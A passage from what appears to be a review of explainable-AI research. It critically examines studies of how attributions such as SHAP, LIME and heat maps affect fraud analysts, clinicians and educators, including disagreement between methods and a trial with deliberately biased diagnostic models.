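| Values from real cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| The same, each feature drawn separately (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
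| Values from counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with a chosen output (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the odds ratios for accuracy differs significantly from 1, but those for clarity vary a lot. If people found the average explanation clear 70% of the time, these ratios would mean they found the zero-baseline version clear about 57% of the time and the joint-marginal version about 78%. The zero baseline's low clarity is unsurprising, since it would count even Dana's poor payment record strongly in her favour. It also made the typical review about 16% longer, so the choice of version had some effect on behaviour.

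For confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of a "strong" rating to about 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but this overstates the result, because the uniform and marginal versions made little or no detectable difference.

The two versions that raised confidence most, the conditional and the counterfactual, were also the ones the neural networks reproduced least accurately. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six. People's confidence therefore rose most with explanations that often put the wrong feature first, and they may have been responding to these errors as well as to the definitions.

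**Statistical power.** Although 3,735 reviews is a lot for this kind of research, it comes to only about 415 for each of the nine conditions if they were evenly divided. If people without explanations were right 75% of the time, the 95% intervals implied by the reported standard errors would allow accuracy as low as 61% with the marginal version and as high as 84% with the joint-marginal one. A fraud department would care about much smaller differences. No version has a proven effect on accuracy, but the versions could still differ.

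### Quality measures and human outcomes

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also scored the eight versions on standard quality measures, including deletion and insertion tests, sensitivity to small changes, and sparsity (how concentrated the scores are on a few features). The zero baseline did best in the deletion test, the uniform version was the least sensitive to small changes, and the filtered conditional version did best on insertion and sparsity. These were also the three versions that people found significantly more confusing than average. In an analysis of individual cases, adjusted for difficulty, no measure was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

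A company that picked its explanations by benchmark could therefore end up with the ones its staff like least. The benchmarks could still be right, because an explanation can be clear without being faithful, and a faithful explanation of a strange model ought to be confusing. People also saw only the top four bars for a model with 54 features, so they couldn't have noticed much of what the benchmarks measured. The case-by-case analysis predicted only clarity and confidence, so it doesn't show whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions, which is the more important question.

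Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, came closer by controlling correctness directly. They showed 200 people artificial time series and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. A highlighted region in each series overlapped the part the AI had used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but there was no conclusive difference between 85% and 100%. So large errors in an explanation impair people's predictions, while the small differences that often separate methods on a benchmark may not. People's ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, which is a reason not to judge other measures against clarity ratings.

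### Is it automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The test for it, as for overreliance, is how people respond when the model is wrong, and an unchanged average can hide that. Suppose someone reviews 100 cases and the model is right about 80 of them:

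| Situation | Follows the model when it is right | Overrules it when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 75 |
| Explanation increases reliance | 71 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 75 |
| Explanation increases only confidence | 65 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 75 |

In the middle row, the reviewer accepts 16 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10, which is clearly overreliance. In the bottom row, the decisions are unchanged. The published results can't distinguish these cases because they don't include how often people followed wrong scores with each version. People made far more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19), but that may be because cases that are hard for a model are also hard for people. Their confidence fell when the model was uncertain or wrong, so they weren't simply trusting it. The researchers have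 released the review records, which others could use to count how often reviewers followed the model's mistakes.

The same pattern can occur even with underreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that was true of these questions, most people would have done better by following it more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. An analyst could overrule the score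 as often as is ideal but still overrule it on the wrong orders.

There is some evidence that explanations didn't make the professional analysts in 2024 complacent. Explanations made them more confident, but the analysts took longer over each order and escalated about as many as they did without them. Automation bias is still a reasonable worry, but these experiments haven't demonstrated it.

### How far the results carry

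The evidence on professional fraud analysts comes from very few people. The same three analysts took part in both experiments at the retailer, and only five of the 37 participants in the Shapley comparison were professionals. Only one of the five datasets in that comparison concerned fraud. The others covered health in pregnancy, income and two kinds of lending, and the main analysis estimated one average effect across all five. That average is useful to someone designing a general tool, but it could hide differences between tasks, such as a version that helps fraud analysts but hinders people assessing health in pregnancy. All three research teams included employees of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so independent replications would be valuable.

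Experience matters particularly for overreliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Online workers with nothing at stake may follow an AI to finish faster.

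Fraud departments are also moving from bar charts to written explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts, in which a language model explains why each alert looks suspicious. In its first month with three full-time analysts, over 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, compared with 61% under the old rules. The new system also detects mules differently, so this improvement can't be attributed to the written explanations, though the analysts said the explanations made their work easier. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated narrative explanations above lists of features. Ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, since at the retailer they rose without any improvement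 in decisions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to images or language. The gap between quality measures and usefulness seems to extend to images, judging by the husky and leaf experiments, and Fel adds that a heat map's complexity was only weakly related to its usefulness. The lack of any gain in accuracy may be more specific to tables. The radiologists who did better with heat maps had to search a whole image, whereas a fraud analyst already has fields such as the billing address on the screen.

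## What happens when clinicians are shown attributions?

Attributions tend to raise clinicians' trust in a model, but there is little good evidence that showing them makes diagnoses more accurate than showing the model's prediction alone. In a trial with 457 clinicians, heat maps did not significantly protect them from being misled by a biased model. Different methods also produce different attributions for the same patient, as they do for the same borrower.

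### Disagreement on patients' data

Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on a model that predicts diabetes from 12 features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among all patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. The three methods ranked some features very differently:

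| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, self-reported | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Body mass index | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Eating vegetables daily | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Heart disease | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The paper gives the highest correlation between two methods as 0.11 in its introduction but 0.24 in its abstract. Recalculating from the published ranks of all 12 features gives 0.11 for SHAP and LIME, −0.45 for SHAP and permutation importance, and −0.30 for LIME and permutation importance. The p-values in the abstract fit the recalculated correlations, so 0.24 is probably a mistake. With only 12 features, none of the correlations differs significantly from zero, and the 95% interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.5 to 0.65.

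The two rankings also measure different things. Permutation importance is based on the model's accuracy over the whole test set, while the LIME ranking combines explanations of 150 individual patients. A feature can affect many predictions but add little to overall accuracy, because other features carry the same information. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan give this as the reason high blood pressure ranks last under permutation importance.

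Missing data also affected the rankings. About 72% of the records had no blood-sugar measurements, so the software filled in the median. Permutation importance works by shuffling a feature's values, and shuffling identical values changes nothing. As a result, HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, looks fairly unimportant even though doctors use it to diagnose diabetes.

The paper's proposed screening system has a more immediate problem. For patients without blood tests, it predicts with an ensemble of three models but bases the SHAP explanation on only one of them, a random forest. The ensemble gives the forest's output a negative weight, so a feature that raises the forest's estimate would appear on the chart as a risk factor even though its effect through the forest is to lower the ensemble's estimate. The system also warns doctors when methods conflict, but it would show this warning for every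 one of these patients, so it couldn't help a doctor pick out the unusual ones.

Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five kinds of model on 615 people's records to tell blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. Across the 20 combinations of model and group, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. Two random lists of five from the 12 features would share about two on average. The paper also reports much higher correlations, 0.92 to 0.96, but these are between the SHAP rankings of different tree-based models, so they show agreement between similar models rather than between SHAP and LIME.

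Here too, the comparison may mix group-level and individual explanations. Alalawi compares LIME's local features with the corresponding SHAP features for each model and group. If the SHAP lists are averages over a whole group, some of the differences come from comparing individual patients with a group average rather than from the methods. The averages would also be unstable, since only 21 people had fibrosis. A fair test would use both methods to explain the same predictions and compare the lists patient by patient. Without that, we can't tell from either study how often a doctor would see conflicting explanations for the same patient.

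### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Researchers often test a medical heat map by checking whether it highlights the place a radiologist would mark. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) did this for 520 findings on chest X-rays. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings when the classifier was a convolutional network and 38.1% when it was a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the finding. On images from one hospital, the convolutional network's maps located 96% of enlarged hearts, though a heart is large and therefore easier to hit.

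A heat map that misses the radiologists' box may still be right about the model, because the model may have used another part of the image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore checked maps against the classifiers themselves. It covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated the changes with the heat map. For Grad-CAM-style maps of two convolutional networks, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.14. One method's maps agreed better with radiologists' boxes under a loose matching standard, but agreed less with the classifier.

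The same conflict appears in pathology. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, found that Grad-CAM++ maps overlapped best with pathologists' outlines of tumours, while SHAP maps scored best on a measure of faithfulness. The paper recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research that needs the most faithful explanations. That seems the wrong way round if pathologists are supposed to catch the model's errors, because they would get the maps that look most like their own reasoning instead of those that best reflect the model's. The overlap scores also cover only tumours that the model detected correctly, so they can't be used to judge its maps when it is wrong.

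In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five saliency maps for a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific.

### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

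The clinicians first saw two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

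| AI shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They might have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly larger, but the trial practically rules out a full recovery.

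Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps did contain clues, because they highlighted irrelevant areas, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. To use these clues, a clinician had to notice that the bright area lay over bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and discount the prediction. The clinicians also saw only three biased predictions from which to spot a pattern.

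These figures give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If clinicians saw a mixture of the two kinds of prediction, AI without heat maps would improve their average accuracy only if fewer than about 20% of the predictions were biased. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. The gap between these limits may be due to chance, and a hospital could apply either one only if it tracked how often the model was biased.

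### Accuracy in other experiments

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. If practice improved accuracy, the map's true benefit may be even smaller, because the map came last. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

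Gains were much larger in some experiments. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 images when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But they read each scan without the map first. The improvement could have come from a second look, or from the hint that the AI had found something, and either would also have made the second reading faster.

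*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of its explanation. Its 121 participants detected 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and about 60% with AI advice. The advice came with the AI's performance figures for one group, feature attributions for another and examples for a third, and all three groups detected between 60% and 62%. The advice itself may explain most of the improvement, since feature attributions did no better than performance figures.

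In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing levels of explanation in a breast cancer task and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

Clinicians can still learn something about a model without diagnosing better. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists who had seen explanations could predict whether an AI would find a collapsed lung on an X-ray, even after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses. This is a success in simulatability, the ability to predict a model's output. It could help radiologists anticipate the AI's mistakes, but they would still have to recognise them as mistakes.

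### Trust and wrong advice

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians attributions from Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals, and rules that list conditions sufficient for the prediction. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2:

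| Average rating | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attributions also had the largest effect on which features participants considered important for the patient. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend attributions as the main kind of explanation. But the differences between kinds were small, and those in trust and understanding were no longer significant when participants rated each kind overall at the end.

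The more serious limitation is that all five patients were invented cases that an expert had confirmed as high-risk, and the model correctly identified every one, so greater trust in it was never misplaced. Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations can improve decisions, but they didn't measure decisions or their accuracy, and a misleading explanation might have received the same ratings.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, provides a useful way to describe what such a design leaves out. It sorts explanations by whether the AI's advice is right and by how medically correct the explanation is:

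| | AI advice is wrong | AI advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is less correct** | Revealing | Confusing |
| **Explanation is more correct** | Misleading | Convincing |

A misleading explanation contains true statements about the X-ray but supports the wrong diagnosis. Under this scheme, an explanation helps when its quality matches the quality of the advice, so improving every explanation would make some wrong advice more persuasive. Brown and colleagues' cases all fall in the right-hand column. An explanation that should reveal an error doesn't necessarily do so. The heat maps that pointed to bone density belong under "revealing", but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial still did much worse than they had without AI.

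### False reassurance about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't meet people's expectations for decisions about individual patients. A heat map doesn't show which feature of a region the model used, so a doctor who notices a bright patch over a suspicious shadow will naturally assume that the model used the shadow. The explanation also only approximates the model, and a doctor can't tell from one chart whether the approximation is good for this patient. A plausible explanation may therefore reassure the doctor without giving grounds for confidence.

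They do find explanations useful for studying a model's overall behaviour, for example when developers search for faults. For decisions about patients, they consider thorough validation a better safeguard, which means measuring the model's accuracy on patients whose data were not used to develop it, including those from other hospitals and different groups.

One reply is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide whether to follow a particular prediction. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, argue that an anaesthetist who gets a risk score without reasons can only trust it blindly or ignore it. Reasons might let the anaesthetist check the score, find something to treat and account for the decision afterwards. But Wang and colleagues concede that clinicians already rely on devices whose workings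 they can't inspect, such as depth-of-anaesthesia monitors, when there is enough evidence of benefit. They also report that no prospective trial has compared surgical patients' outcomes when AI is used with and without explanations.

The gap raised in the reply is real, but explanations fill it only if clinicians can use them to tell good predictions from bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues tested almost exactly this, and their result supports the sceptics, at least for heat maps. An attribution may also fail to identify something to treat, because a feature that raises a risk score need not cause the risk.

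Explanations can sometimes support validation. A developer who sees heat maps repeatedly highlight bone in elderly patients can test the model on patients over 80 and fix any problems before doctors use it. This requires many cases and access to the model, which a doctor at the bedside usually doesn't have.

### Reliability on similar patients

A hospital could also tell its doctors how often the model has been right about patients like the one they are treating. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The participants did not report understanding the system any better.

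That result is almost the opposite of what happened with the fraud analysts, who grew more confident without making better decisions. It also makes sense. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of patients overall but was correct for only 12 of the last 20 who resembled the current patient. A doctor who knows only the first figure would probably accept the prediction, but one who knows the second has a reason to order another test. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a record of the model's errors with patients over 80 would have exposed the bias without anyone needing to interpret a heat map, although nobody has tested this.

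This approach has difficulties too. Twelve correct predictions out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 39% to 78%. With 200 similar patients and the same success rate, the range would narrow to 53% to 67%, but finding 200 would probably mean including patients who are less alike. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar, just as someone has to choose a baseline for SHAP.

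The past records can also be wrong. Malcom and Smith quote a researcher's example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model that learned to repeat those missed diagnoses would look reliable for women if the hospital checked it against the same records.

There is still little evidence for local reliability figures, and a trial with doctors treating their own patients would be a much stronger test. But these figures bear more directly than attributions do on whether a doctor should trust a particular prediction.

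### What clinicians ask for

In interviews, clinicians describe a more limited role for explanations than many developers have in mind. One HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation only if the AI's estimate of a patient's risk differed from their own. This saves time, but when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, nobody looks at the explanation.

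Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care units. Their main requests were:

- information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs (10 of 14)
- the patient's history and other conditions (9)
- short explanations that they could choose whether to open (7)
- the model's level of certainty and possible biases (6)

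A faithful attribution can give clinicians no new information. If a patient's long stay in hospital raises the risk score, a chart should show that, but one nurse pointed out that staff already know that long stays bring complications. Users elsewhere also commonly want short explanations. Of Brown and colleagues' 39 participants, 30 preferred to see only the top few features, though 18 wanted more than one kind of explanation.

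Rahman and colleagues also showed the participants explanations of the same alert from two different methods. For one patient, the first method's top feature was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and the second method didn't list that sign. The clinicians mostly weren't troubled by such conflicts, as long as the alert was accurate. They treated an alert as a reason to go and examine the patient, which they would do whichever explanation they saw.

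That attitude is sensible when an alert only prompts a visit. But every alert in the study was correct, so the interviews don't show how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. Some clinicians also judged explanations by whether they matched their own view. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Participants in Krishna and colleagues' study often chose between LIME and SHAP in a similar way.

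Rahman and colleagues' participants thought that junior staff would benefit most from explanations, because they are still learning which signs matter. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that some worried novices would follow recommendations without asking whether they suited the patient. Junior staff may therefore be less able than others to notice a bad explanation, even though they want explanations most.

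Clinicians also need to know what to do when the system is wrong. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted guidance on using the output in their work. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with the AI's errors.

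## What do teachers learn from explanations of student predictions?

Many people who start a free online course never finish it, and researchers have built models to identify those at risk. These models use a student's activity on the course website, such as when they play or pause a video and submit a quiz, to predict whether they will pass. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention* that predictions improve learning only if someone intervenes in time. An attribution is supposed to help a teacher decide how to intervene, for instance by showing that irregular study hours lowered a student's predicted chance of passing.

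Vinitra Swamy and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne have tested this idea in a series of studies. They found that explanations depended more on the method used to generate them than on the course. When educators compared a LIME chart, a SHAP chart and a deliberately wrong decoy, they chose the decoy almost as often as the LIME chart.

### Five explanations of the same predictions

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) studied five EPFL courses: two runs of digital signal processing, and one each on geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. They removed students who, after two weeks, were almost certain to fail, which left 19,805 of 75,992 students. For each week they calculated 42 features describing how regularly students worked, how engaged they were, how they used the videos and whether they kept to the schedule, so a ten-week course produced 420 inputs per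 student. They trained the same type of neural network on each course, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for students who passed and for those who failed) ranged from 91% to 97%.

They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course. Besides LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values, they used the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which looks for what must be absent for a prediction to stay the same, and DiCE, which looks for small changes that would reverse it. To compare such different outputs, they turned each one into a list of importance scores from 0 to 1:

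| Method | Original output | Conversion before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Signed weights | Dropped the signs |
| KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP | Signed contributions | Dropped the signs |
| CEM | An altered student record | Multiplied each feature's change by its standard deviation |
| DiCE | Altered records with the opposite prediction | Used the software's own importance scores |

They compared the lists using Spearman's rank correlation, Jensen-Shannon distance and principal component analysis. Jensen-Shannon distance measures how differently two lists spread their total importance over the features. Principal component analysis reduces each long list to a few coordinates, so that similar lists appear close together on a plot.

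On the plot, the lists clustered by method rather than by course. The two SHAP variants were nearly identical, DiCE was close to them, CEM was further away and LIME furthest. For one signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists included 13 different features in total. Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of method influenced the scores much more than the model or the data did.

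### How much of the difference comes from the conversion?

LIME's distance from the other methods may be largely due to one setting. A follow-up paper, *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023), attributes LIME's short lists to its default limit of ten features. If the same limit applied in 2022, at least 410 of the 420 inputs in a ten-week course got a score of zero, which alone would produce a low correlation. When a ranking of 420 inputs keeps only its top ten and the rest are set to zero, its rank correlation with the original is only 0.26, even though the two lists never put any pair of inputs in opposite orders.

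Converting CEM's output into feature scores also involved a choice between multiplying and dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose the altered record changes two features by 0.2 each, and their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying gives scores of 0.06 and 0.02, so the more variable feature ranks first. Dividing would measure each change relative to the feature's usual spread and give scores of 0.67 and 2, so the less variable feature would rank first.

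Dropping the signs could have hidden some disagreement. If LIME counted frequent pausing in a student's favour and SHAP counted it equally against them, the converted scores would match. In two courses in the follow-up, SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student attempted as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or a sign of success.

The study shows that a teacher would see different explanations from these methods at these settings, but its distances don't measure how much the methods themselves disagree. All five networks also had the same design and the same kinds of features. If similar habits predict success in every course, a good method should give similar explanations for all of them, so we should expect some clustering by method rather than by course.

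### A test against the curriculum

Swamy and colleagues also looked for a way to check which explanations were right. The instructor of a signal-processing course gave them a map showing which earlier weeks each week's material depended on. They trained new networks to predict whether a student would do better than average on the assignment for week 5 or week 9, then checked whether LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM gave weight to the prerequisite weeks.

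For week 5, all three methods gave some importance to behaviour in week 4, which taught prerequisite skills. But week 4 also comes immediately before week 5, so its importance may reflect recency instead. Week 9 is a better test because its prerequisites were taught in weeks 5 and 6. For week 9, LIME missed the connection, PermutationSHAP gave somewhat more weight to assignment behaviour in week 6, and CEM picked out only one video feature from the two prerequisite weeks.

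An explanation that missed every prerequisite wouldn't necessarily have been wrong. The features recorded what students did, not how well they understood the material, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not have relied on prerequisites.

### Educators choose between LIME, SHAP and a decoy

In the 2023 follow-up, Swamy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on nine courses and interviewed 26 university educators, five of them in a pilot. Each of the other 21 imagined teaching one course while a colleague taught a related one. They first chose the features they expected to distinguish students who passed from those who failed. Then, for each course, they saw three unlabelled charts of average feature importance and picked the one they trusted most. One chart came from LIME, one came from SHAP, and the third was a decoy made by swapping the signs of passing and failing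 in a contrastive explanation.

| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, taught partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **13** | **12** |

The decoy received 29% of the choices, close to the 33% expected from random picking. Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses. If each educator's two choices had been independent, with the probabilities in the table, the expected number would be about four. The interviews therefore give no sign that individual educators preferred one method's style.

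The educators didn't choose at random, though. Eight out of ten chose SHAP for one course, and nine out of eleven chose LIME for another. Swamy and colleagues think that people trusted the chart that best matched their existing beliefs, which is how some data scientists and doctors also chose between explanations. But the evidence for this is thin, because the features that educators had picked in advance matched their chosen chart only 26% of the time, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the rejected charts matched less often.

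The decoy was also hard to detect because it listed plausible features with the wrong signs. Fraud analysts could tell real explanations from placebos, but those placebos listed random or irrelevant features. A bar on the passing side meant the feature mattered for students who passed, but not necessarily that more of it was better. Educators found this hard to understand, and a reader who can't say what a sign means is unlikely to notice that it is wrong. The educators also saw averages over many students, so they couldn't check a chart against anyone they had taught.

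### Can people act on a bad explanation?

Even so, 18 of the 21 educators suggested at least one improvement to a course. They were now looking at the features whose importance differed most between the two courses, based on results pooled across explainers. For the programming courses, 70% suggested changing the curriculum, for example by reordering the material, and 55% suggested redistributing the problems. For the other pair, the most common suggestions were redistributing problems (45.5%) and shortening videos (36.4%).

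Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations are useful for course design. It does show that educators can turn a list of features into a plan. In the numerical analysis scenario, they learned that the time students took per correct quiz answer was a sign of failure late in the course. Several reasoned that the late quizzes got hard too abruptly and proposed easier warm-up questions.

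The idea is sensible, but it came mostly from their teaching experience. The score didn't show that the quizzes were too abrupt, and an experienced teacher might have suggested warm-up questions, shorter videos or reminders without seeing a chart. The study had no group that worked without explanations or with the decoy alone, so the 86% can't be attributed to the explanations.

An explanation can be useful just as a prompt, because a teacher who starts thinking about late quizzes may improve them even if the model never used that feature. But then the explanation's faithfulness hardly matters, and a checklist of common problems might work as well for less money. Faithfulness matters more if the aim is to help a particular student. If the model's warning was based on missed quizzes, a teacher who tells the student to watch more videos may use up the little time the student has. To find out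 what explanations add, researchers could randomly give teachers a real explanation, a decoy or none, and compare their students' results.

### Models built to be readable

Because the methods disagreed, the EPFL group developed models with built-in explanations. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which one part takes all of a student's features and selects a few, and another part predicts from those alone. A second version selects groups of features, such as those measuring effort or regularity, and has a separate small network for each group.

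On four online courses, the first version used only about 10% of the 45 features for each student. It was clearly more accurate than an ordinary network on two courses and about as accurate on the other two. On one course, balanced accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.8%, using data from only the first 40% of the course.

Swamy and colleagues say that these explanations are guaranteed to be faithful, but the guarantee covers only which features the predicting part of the model received. That part is still a neural network, so the explanations don't show how it combined those features. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, a doctoral thesis that brings these studies together, Swamy (2025) acknowledges that the selecting part is also a black box. Swamy defends this by arguing that users need to know which features the model used, not why it selected them.

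However, the choice of features can itself carry information. Suppose the selecting part passes on only video time for students who rarely submit quizzes, and only regularity for everyone else. The predicting part could learn to predict "fail" whenever it receives video time, whatever the value. The explanation would then list video time, although the missing quizzes determined the prediction.

Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to rate explanations for four students on a scale from 1 to 5. The two other readable designs they compared were a neural additive model (NAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which describes a student by similarity to typical examples.

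| Rating | InterpretCC, features | InterpretCC, groups | SENN | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Helps me judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Helps me give the student feedback | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Detailed enough | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Every detail is necessary | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |

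Overall, teachers preferred the version that selects individual features. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP, so it can't show that teachers prefer readable models to post-hoc explanations. The researchers also had to rework the SENN and NAM explanations heavily for a non-technical audience. Since educators had often trusted a decoy, such ratings are weak evidence of whether teachers understood the model.

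Another approach is to use a model simple enough for software to compute its Shapley values exactly. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) found that such a model, based on a few meaningful features, matched deep networks on the tested benchmarks at predicting whether a student would answer the next question correctly. Exact scores have no sampling error, but people can still misread them. For one student with a 54.4% predicted chance, the paper explains the near-even odds by a difficult question (−0.815) offset by growing mastery of the skill (+0.356). These scores are in log-odds, where zero means a 50% chance, and they add up to −0.459. A teacher who looked only at these two scores would miss that the starting value and the other features must have contributed about +0.64 to reach 54.4%.

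### When the reasons change

A teacher may also get a different explanation after a routine model update. For the thesis, Swamy retrained the same type of network on the same data five times, changing only the random numbers at the start of training. For a signal-processing course, accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the CEM score for time spent on videos in week 10 ranged from 0 to 0.34. Each explanation may have been faithful to its own model, but a student's advice could still change after an update.

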